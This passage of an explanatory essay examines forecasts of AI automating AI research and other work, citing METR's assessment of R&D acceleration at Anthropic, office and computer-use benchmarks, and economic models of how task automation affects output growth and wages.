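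The August update adds a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

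The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and starting there would delay the date by about two years. His estimate of the doubling time draws on two surveys of Anthropic employees, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in the first and 4 in the second, seven months later. He chose a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is doubling more slowly.

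### Erdil's objections

In April 2025 Erdil called a software-only loop unlikely. He argued that describing a researcher's work as writing code and interpreting results leaves out a lot of messy detail. He therefore expected AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. If he is right, the last column of the first table is closer to the truth, and the loop starts after most of the range has been crossed.

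He also expected shortages of compute and data to limit research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and coding and four for running experiments. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take four weeks, which is 2.5 times as fast. Adding more AI researchers would not shorten it further if they needed the same experiments.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI with better research taste would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. In August, Lifland's median estimate was that the best researchers get four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. On that estimate, AI with the best human taste could get four times as much value as a median researcher from the same compute, but a tenfold gain from taste alone would require better judgement than any person has. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI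 labour to choose research that needs less compute. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because even a perfectly chosen experiment takes chips and time.

Erdil's remaining objection is that many important software improvements work only in large models, so software efficiency is not a simple multiplier. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore run out of useful discoveries, however many AI researchers it had. The August update also expresses doubt that one number for training compute can determine what AI can do.

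Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments against such a speed-up "not very strong" and said that if they failed, it would have about a 50% chance of happening. This implies roughly a 20% chance that the arguments fail.

A speedup well below tenfold would still matter, since growing three times as fast cuts a ten-year crossing almost in half in the first table. Someone could therefore accept Erdil's 10% and still expect research automation to shorten the transition by years. He also considers a broader loop plausible, in which AI automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips and data. That loop starts too late to bring forward the automation of most remote work.

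### Whether AI research is an early task

In his December 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox, Erdil listed AI research and software engineering among the tasks that would be automated early, which fits awkwardly with his later scepticism. For research, most of the conflict goes away because the essay lists only the "abstract reasoning parts" of the job. A researcher also has to notice that a data file is corrupted, persuade colleagues to share chips, and decide when a disappointing result deserves another month. AI could be excellent at proposing experiments long before it could do all of this.

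The distinction works less well for software engineering. The essay lists "software engineering roles", which suggests whole jobs, though it says AI may only partially automate the listed tasks. By May 2025 Erdil and his colleagues were arguing that AI would soon write most code, but that the full job would be among the last white-collar jobs to be automated. His view of software engineering seems to have changed, or at least become more cautious.

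Distinguishing parts of a job from the whole job also weakens his case against early acceleration. By Davidson's low estimate, research output rises by two-thirds if AI can do 40% of the work, and fivefold if it can do 80%. Even if the last parts of a researcher's job are as hard as any remote task, research would speed up a great deal before AI could do them. The size of the speedup depends on what share of the work AI can do early, and on whether there is enough compute for the extra experiments.

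### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each task Claude had led. The share rose sharply, but it doesn't measure how fast research is progressing. AI might lead many small jobs that no one would otherwise have done, while people still do the few that determine how good the next model is.

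Reports from employees are weaker evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. A METR study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

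Measurements of real tasks point to slower progress than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to show that the length of task AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Redwood Research finds that time horizons on tasks chosen at random from AI companies' internal work are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, though that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Neither comparison measures how much AI speeds up research, since AI could still save researchers a lot of time by doing many short tasks.

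The best evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

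Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. The 80% figure is a judgement rather than an experimental result, since nobody can observe the same company working without AI.

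Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR discloses that Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

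Anthropic's own earlier finding, published in August, was slightly lower: AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between "less than two" and "about two" is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

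### How the forecasts changed in November

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

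Several simple extrapolations in the update give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extends Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated and gives late 2027. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. That date deserves less weight because the model had assigned such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so it was probably wrong about something, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters could not settle on an explanation for the model's error, and they published quickly, warning that the post might contain mistakes.

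In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

If only software sped up, it would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast, at the industry's recent rates, to make total effective compute grow 1.7 times as fast. By Davidson's formulas, this would correspond to AI doing between 29% and 64% of research tasks. The calculation is rough because Anthropic's mix of computation and software may differ from the industry's, and the company's index does not directly measure effective compute.

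In April 2025, Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's finding is evidence against that prediction, at least for one company and for tasks that are easy to check. The speed-up is still far below the tenfold one to which he gave a 10% chance. If software progress at Anthropic is now about 2.8 times as fast, reaching ten times would take almost two more doublings. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

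## Evidence on how widely tasks differ

No study has measured compute thresholds for a representative set of tasks. To do so, researchers would have to train models at many levels of compute, test each one on a sample of the economy's work, and record the level at which each task became possible. Even then, they would find only the thresholds that AI had already passed, and would miss the highest ones, which determine how long AI takes to cross the whole range.

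Researchers have instead measured the length of tasks AI can complete in different fields, and the share of tasks it completes in different kinds of work. These results show how uneven AI's abilities are, but converting them into orders of magnitude of compute requires further assumptions.

### How far some fields lag behind software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons mostly from published benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tests such as OSWorld, in which a model operates ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

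The size of such a gap in years depends on how fast the slower field improves:

delay = log₂(ratio of the two horizons) × doubling time in the slower field

A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). These take 2.2 years at four months per doubling and 3.9 years at seven months, the average for software from 2019 to 2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column of the table uses the 20-month doubling time that METR found for Tesla's self-driving software.

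| Gap between horizons | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | 22 years |

METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. With effective compute growing by about 1.15 OOMs a year, a delay of two to four years corresponds to roughly 2.5 to 4.5 OOMs. That is close to Davidson's four-OOM gap, but the conversion assumes that effective compute alone drove progress in both fields.

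Newer results suggest that computer use has kept improving but has not caught up. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original test. The original tasks take people about two minutes. The same model fully completes only 20.6% of the new tasks, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. In METR's software tests, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If that also holds for computer use, the two scores imply a time horizon of 13 to 20 minutes in mid-2026.

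The horizon was about two minutes in March 2025 and doubled roughly three times over the next 15 months. In software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more by May 2026, which is still at least 50 to 75 times longer. The two fields therefore seem to be improving in parallel, with software about two or three years ahead.

The delay may not be due to a shortage of compute. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix without a larger model. But inaccurate clicks can't explain the whole gap, because models were about as far behind on WebArena, a test of website use in which they can read the page's code instead of looking at a picture of it.

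Driving, the only physical task in METR's comparison, improves much more slowly than software. Tesla's system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, while software doubled every four months, or three times a year. At those rates, the gap between them grows about fivefold every year. If most physical work progressed like driving, its gap with desk work would also keep widening, and an estimate of the delay in automating physical work based on today's gap would be too short. But one company's driving system is weak evidence about robots that cook or fit pipes.

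The comparison also leaves out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several OOMs, but this is a forecast about work nobody has tested, and several OOMs of task length are not the same as several OOMs of compute. By the table above, a ten-thousandfold gap could mean a delay of four to 22 years.

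### The same model on different kinds of work

The most realistic test of office work may be the one in *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. When the test came out, the best model matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

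AI does much worse on real freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed on the hiring site Upwork, such as 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 met this standard on 6.3% of the projects.

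| Test | Work | Time it takes a person | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Reports, spreadsheets and other office documents | 7 hours (average) | 84.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Short tasks in ordinary programs | About 2 minutes (median) | 78.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long workflows, often across several programs | 1.6 hours (median) | About 13% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | 11.5 hours (median) | 6.3% |

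Task length doesn't determine this order, since GPT-5.5 does far better on seven-hour office tasks than on 1.6-hour computer workflows. Different graders scored the tasks by different standards, so the scores don't form a single scale, but the differences are too large to come from grading alone.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point to how much of the work each test leaves out. GDPval puts everything a model needs in the prompt and attached files. The freelance projects also come with complete instructions, but they often ask for images, video or sound, which AI handles less well than text. A third test, APEX-Agents, covers banking, consulting and law, and the model must find the useful files among irrelevant ones. Its tasks take only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Part of the gap exists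 because the creators of APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI.

Missing information makes even familiar tasks harder. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out hints such as where to find figures or how to format the result. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, and guessed when they should have asked, but they rarely failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

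If these weaknesses explain the differences between the tests, the spread may depend less on the subject of the work than on how much AI must discover and remember. Automating law and animation would then require many of the same improvements, so tasks in both fields could become automatable at around the same time, even if AI is much better at law today.

Estimates of how much work AI can do also depend on how finely the work is divided. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks have about 27 checkpoints each, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests professional workflows from 55 sub-industries, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an average score of 77.4% but passes 45.9% of tasks. Dividing work into Korinek and Suh's very small tasks would therefore give a much higher automated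 share than counting whole workflows.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These probably include partial credit, so it is fairer to compare them with the partial score of 54.8% than with the 20.6%. The scores suggest rapid progress on the steps within workflows, but they don't show how many workflows the newer models can finish.

A large difference in scores can also correspond to a short delay. The best score on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, which means the odds of success rose about sevenfold. Another thirtyfold increase in the odds would bring the score up to GPT-5.5's on GDPval. If the odds kept multiplying at the same rate, that further increase would take less than two years.

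This may be optimistic, because the testers also gave newer models better software, a second AI to criticise drafts, and budgets of $50 to $150 per project instead of $30. They also found that scores are hard to check without human reviewers. GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% with an automated grader but 6.3% with human reviewers, partly because judging a 3D model requires the same computer skills as making one. Tests that rely on AI graders may therefore miss some of the differences between tasks.

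The freelance projects are also evidence against ranking tasks by how long they take people. AI's success rate didn't fall as projects took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't work for this mix of tasks. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which take a skilled person little time. Erdil notes that a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for AI.

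Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives a starker contrast. At the time, the best systems completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's two-minute tasks, but they could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Evidence that abilities rise together

Uneven scores at one time don't show how AI improves over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two patterns of improvement. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, then at the next group. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at nearly everything. The standard threshold model, with a sharp threshold for each task, would produce a series of crashing waves.

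Researchers tested 41 language models on written examples of 6,648 tasks from the O\*NET database. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings, and a response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models, 60% of responses succeeded. Average success rates ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered the paperwork but not the physical repairs.

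The results suggest broad, gradual improvement. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and newer frontier models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to more than 70%.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how far success on long tasks lags behind success on short ones. In mid-2024, the frontier models' estimated success rate was 67% on tasks that take people six minutes and 44% on tasks that take five days. Success was rising by eight to ten points a year, so the lag was only two or three years, or about three OOMs at 1.15 OOMs a year.

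This range is narrow partly because of how Mertens and colleagues chose the tasks. They used GPT-4 to keep only tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. The study therefore excludes much of the messy work that AI does poorly in the computer-use tests. It's good evidence that AI improves broadly within office writing and analysis, but it doesn't show that the spread is narrow across office work as a whole.

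Success falls about four times as steeply with task length in METR's software tests as in the O\*NET study, so METR's results look more like crashing waves. Mertens and colleagues found that leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed this difference. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take would have to be implausibly large to explain it. They think the most likely reason is that software tasks usually have definite right answers, while other work involves a wider mix of skills and more than one acceptable result.

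Reliability may matter more than task length. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most of these tasks by 2030, and to achieve near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by about 2035. AI could therefore take about ten years to go from succeeding at a task slightly more than half the time to almost never failing. That is several times the delay between the shortest and longest tasks in the study.

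Tasks differ greatly in how reliable AI must be. A marketing assistant can use AI that writes six usable drafts out of ten and discard the rest, but a pharmacist can't accept that error rate for doses. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, because each increase in data and model size helps less than the last. In their estimates for computer vision, firms often save the most by having AI do part of a task and people do the rest. Two tasks that need the same skill could therefore have compute thresholds several orders of magnitude apart because mistakes have much worse consequences in one of them.

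Combined scores such as Epoch AI's capabilities index also provide evidence that abilities rise together. A single score works if a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. METR describes the standard statistical version of this idea, in which the chance of success depends on one number for the model's ability and another for the task's difficulty.

A common factor like this supports the idea that tasks have an order, but it doesn't mean their thresholds are close together. Children who are good at arithmetic are usually good at algebra too, yet they learn algebra years later. An index could likewise predict every model's scores accurately even if the thresholds for the easiest and hardest tasks were ten OOMs apart.

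The correlation can also look stronger than it is, because almost all scores rise over time. Comparing models released close together is a better test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at automating business workflows, by 69% to 60%, and also did better at reasoning over professional documents. But on the firm's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took about half as many steps per task, so its lower score may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability.

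### Why saturated benchmarks reveal little about the hardest tasks

Scores on benchmarks meant to be hard have often risen quickly. On OSWorld, where people scored about 73% on the original version, the best systems went from a little over 40% to 83.5% on the revised one. GDPval's top score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% within a few generations of models. These gains don't by themselves show that AI will soon be able to do the remaining tasks.

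But benchmark designers choose tasks that are moderately hard for current AI, as Davidson noted when he estimated the gap. They also prefer tasks that are cheap to run and easy to grade, and these are the easiest tasks for developers to train models on. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field.

A rapid rise in benchmark scores can be misleading, because it can happen whether the thresholds for all tasks are spread narrowly or widely. Suppose thresholds cover ten OOMs, but every task in a benchmark has its threshold in the second OOM. If effective compute grows by 1.15 OOMs a year, AI goes from failing the whole benchmark to passing all of it in about ten months. Crossing the remaining eight OOMs takes another seven years.

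A test also can't measure further progress once a model scores near 100%. A score near zero is just as hard to interpret, because the model might be half an OOM or ten OOMs from success. The top score on the freelance projects barely moved for a period before it rose steeply, and nobody could have predicted the timing of that rise from the low scores alone.

Judged by its score on the old version of OSWorld, Opus 4.8 had nearly mastered using a computer, but it failed four-fifths of the tasks in the new version. Even the new version includes only tasks with solutions that designers could define and check, which excludes work such as running a department or calming a distressed patient.

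Brand and Burnham expect that a model with top marks on these tests would change office work the way coding tools have changed programming. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking. They don't think top marks would mean AI could do whole jobs.

### Whether one scale of compute can rank tasks

The threshold model assumes that more chips, better software and bigger models all move AI along the same line.

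Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence that model size and newer methods aren't interchangeable. Among models of a similar age, larger ones had a clear advantage on short tasks but only a modest one on long tasks. Newer models improved on both by about the same amount. The comparison isn't a clean test of compute, because a model's size only partly determines the compute used to train it. But it suggests that making a model ten times larger may not produce the same abilities as finding a method ten times as efficient.

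*GATE* treats better algorithms as a single multiplier but notes that their benefits may vary with scale. If new methods help most in very large training runs, effective compute grows faster as runs get bigger, and AI automates the hardest tasks sooner than a steady trend would suggest. If the benefits shrink with scale, those tasks take longer to automate.

The model also leaves out the amount and quality of data, which Erdil and his colleagues think are the main reason AI agents are narrow. If they are right, companies might automate the remaining tasks one at a time as they collect records or build practice environments, which would make automation more gradual. But a new source of data could instead make automation more abrupt. For example, if a method for training AI to remember instructions and notice its own mistakes worked across many programs, it could make a large share of the OSWorld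 2.0 workflows possible at once.

Some work also depends on steps that must happen in order. A thousand copies of a model can read a thousand contracts at the same time, but they can't negotiate the tenth round of a deal before the ninth has finished. Training on such tasks is slow too, because when a plan takes months to succeed or fail, the model gets few chances to learn from the results. More chips do little to shorten these delays, so the last tasks could be automated slowly even while effective compute grows fast. Simulations that compress months of feedback into hours could remove the delay for many tasks at once.

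With distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, the training compute needed to automate a task depends on who is training the model. The first developer to automate the task may need an enormous training run, while a competitor that can learn from the resulting model needs much less. Distillation makes copies cheaper and spreads the ability to more companies, so automation could follow more suddenly, although the date when AI can first do the task doesn't move forward. If the smaller models copy the common cases well but fail on rare ones, they would instead automate the easy part of each job early and leave the rest to people.

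Automating physical work also requires hardware, but *GATE* includes no separate obstacle for physical tasks. A household robot needs motors, sensors and hands as well as a trained model, and factories have to build every robot. This would spread the automation of physical work over time even if AI could control any robot perfectly. But if the hardware became good and cheap first, one better control model could quickly make many kinds of manual work automatable.

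Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that new methods change what a given amount of compute can do, so the amount AI needs under today's methods is a poor guide to how much it will need later. Measuring effective compute partly addresses this, because a method that is ten times as efficient counts as another OOM. But this works only if the method helps with all tasks about equally, and forecasts also assume that such gains arrive at a fairly steady rate.

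Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly over six OOMs and AI has reached the middle of the range. A discovery that made training 100 times as efficient for every task would move AI forward by two OOMs, enough to do another third of all tasks as soon as a developer trained a model with it. Two OOMs is more than four years of software progress at the recent rate of 0.45 OOMs a year. If the discovery helped only with the hardest tasks, it would bring their thresholds closer to the rest, and automation would speed up near the end. If it helped only with tasks that AI was already close to doing, those tasks would be automated in an early burst, followed by a long wait for the others.

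Smaller discoveries that each help with a different kind of work would produce nearly gradual automation, though not in the order that compute alone predicts. The broad improvement that Mertens and colleagues found fits this pattern better than it fits rare, enormous jumps. However, their data cover only about three years of language models, too short a period to rule out a new method of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

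## What gradual task automation does to output and wages

A steady rise in the automated share of tasks can change output very unevenly, because most production requires many kinds of work at once. If AI could write unlimited software but people still had to install every machine that runs it, output would soon depend on how many machines they could install. Installation would then be a bottleneck task, which is a task that production requires, that other tasks can't replace, and that limits growth until AI can do it.

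Automating one more task raises output only a little while many tasks remain unautomated, but much more when only a few remain, because each is then a large part of what limits output. The economy can therefore change slowly at first and very fast later, even if AI automates the same number of tasks every year.

### How tasks combine into output

*GATE* combines tasks with a constant-elasticity formula, which economists use to describe how well one input can replace another:

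labour aggregate = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the labour on task i, from people and AI together, relative to its starting amount, and the average covers all tasks. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily tasks replace each other. If ρ were 1, extra work on one task would fully make up for less work on another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the aggregate depends on the tasks with the lowest xᵢ. The default in *GATE* is −0.65.

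Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks and people keep doing the other half as before. Ten times as much labour on the automated half raises the aggregate only 2.1-fold. A hundred times as much raises it 2.7-fold, and an unlimited amount raises it 2.9-fold. Because ρ is negative, a huge xᵢ raised to the power ρ is almost zero, so in the limit only the human tasks count:

highest possible aggregate = (1 − A)^(1/ρ)

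where A is the automated share.

This limit assumes that people stay in their old tasks. By default, *GATE* lets them move freely to tasks AI can't yet do. When 90% of tasks are automated, the whole workforce can work on the remaining 10%. That puts ten times as many people on each task, which makes the limit ten times higher.

Output also depends on capital, such as buildings and machinery. In *GATE*, output is proportional to the labour aggregate raised to the power 0.65, times capital raised to the power 0.35. If capital stays fixed, output rises much less than the labour aggregate. If capital eventually rises by the same factor as output, output rises by the same factor as the labour aggregate.

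| Automated share | Highest labour aggregate, workers stay | Highest labour aggregate, workers move | Highest output with fixed capital, workers stay | Highest output with fixed capital, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times | 10 times | 45 times |
| 99% | 1,200 times | 120,000 times | 100 times | 2,000 times |

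Output growth can accelerate even when automation proceeds at a steady pace. If the automated share of tasks rises by ten percentage points a year, AI labour is unlimited, workers stay where they are and capital keeps pace, output grows by 18% in the first year, 41% in the sixth and 190% in the ninth.

These figures depend heavily on ρ, and there is little evidence for its value. *GATE* derives ρ from estimates that put the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), between 0.45 and 0.87. If 90% of tasks are automated and workers don't move to other tasks, the lower estimate limits output to about 7 times its starting level, and the higher one to about 5 million times. The estimates also describe the economy as a whole, and individual tasks may be easier or harder to replace.

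Moving workers out of automated tasks matters most when tasks are poor substitutes. At a ρ of −5, the lowest value *GATE* allows, automating 90% of tasks raises the labour aggregate only 1.6-fold if workers stay in their original tasks, but 16-fold if they move to the tasks that remain. Real economies lie between these cases, because a displaced translator can retrain as a nurse but only over several years.

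### Growth in the GATE simulations

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth in world output can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year.

The main cause is that AI turns labour into something the economy can build. An ordinary economy can use its output to build more factories, but it can't build more workers, so each new factory adds less than the last. In *GATE*, output also pays for chips and research, which provide more digital workers to produce more output. The limits in the table still apply. Automating the first 30% of tasks can raise the labour aggregate at most 2.5-fold, enough for about five years of 20% growth. After that, fast growth requires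 AI to take over more tasks.

Growth starts so early because investment in the model is enormous. An imaginary planner, who knows in advance how automation will go, chooses all investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while Epoch AI expects actual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

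One simulation changes three assumptions together: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth is then 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century, but it still becomes explosive around full automation. Even with the first two changes, the model's planner invests about 15% of world output in AI at the start, which is far from how real investors behave.

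The model also leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and companies with enough market power to restrict supply, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out scientific progress beyond chips and AI software, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither confident belief in explosive growth nor confident scepticism about it is well supported. They contrast their results with the forecast of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. In the table's most restrictive case, with fixed capital and no reallocation of workers, unlimited AI labour on 2% of tasks would add that much.

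The simulations support the conclusion that, if AI labour becomes plentiful, growth can rise far above its historical average long before AI can do everything. They give weaker support for any particular growth rate, because the date and size of the rise depend on investment, which the model overstates.

### If AI never does every task

Some tasks might stay with people permanently, because the law reserves them for people or because customers insist on a person. Such tasks would limit how much output can rise, but the limit may be very high. The next table shows how long output could grow by 30% a year before reaching it, if AI labour is unlimited and capital keeps pace.

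| Highest share AI ever automates | Years of 30% growth, workers stay | Years of 30% growth, workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 90% | 14 | 22 |
| 99% | 27 | 45 |

Explosive growth therefore doesn't require full automation in this kind of model. An economy that kept a tenth of its tasks for people could still become 35 to 345 times as productive. After reaching that ceiling, it would again depend on other sources of growth.

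With a long tail of difficult tasks, by contrast, automation slows down but never stops. Suppose AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If workers move and capital keeps pace, output grows about 2.5 times as fast as the remaining share of tasks shrinks. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year adds about 2.5% to output a year, and automating 10% adds about 31% a year, even though some tasks always remain.

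If compute keeps growing at its recent rate of about 1.15 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, each OOM would have to automate about 9% of the remaining tasks to give 31% economic growth. If compute grew by half an OOM a year, the figure would be about 19%. In either case, people would still do about a third of the original tasks after ten years. Explosive growth is therefore possible even with a very wide spread of thresholds, provided that AI labour is abundant on the automated tasks and displaced workers keep finding work in the others.

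### When automation lowers wages

Automation can raise output without raising wages. Korinek and Suh describe two opposing effects of automation on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do. It also pushes displaced workers into fewer tasks, where their work becomes less scarce and therefore less valuable.

Their model treats machines as ordinary capital, in limited supply. It starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. The table shows what further automation does if capital doesn't grow.

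| Automated share | Output compared with the start | Wages compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19% higher | 17% lower |
| 80% | 31% higher | 56% lower |
| 82% | 31% higher | 64% lower |

Once 82% of tasks can be automated, so many people compete for the remaining tasks that a worker earns no more than a machine doing the same amount of work. Being able to automate more tasks then changes nothing until someone builds more machines. The economy would reach that point at 91% if it had ten units of capital for each unit of labour.

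Building machines raises wages again by making people scarce relative to capital. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the growth of capital. In their simulation, when full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before AI can do every task. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output growth later settles at 18% a year in both cases. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make people scarce again.

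Wages can rise forever only if task complexity has no upper limit and its distribution has a thick enough tail, meaning that AI takes over the remaining tasks slowly enough for capital accumulation to keep ahead of automation. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run result to the settings of their simulations.

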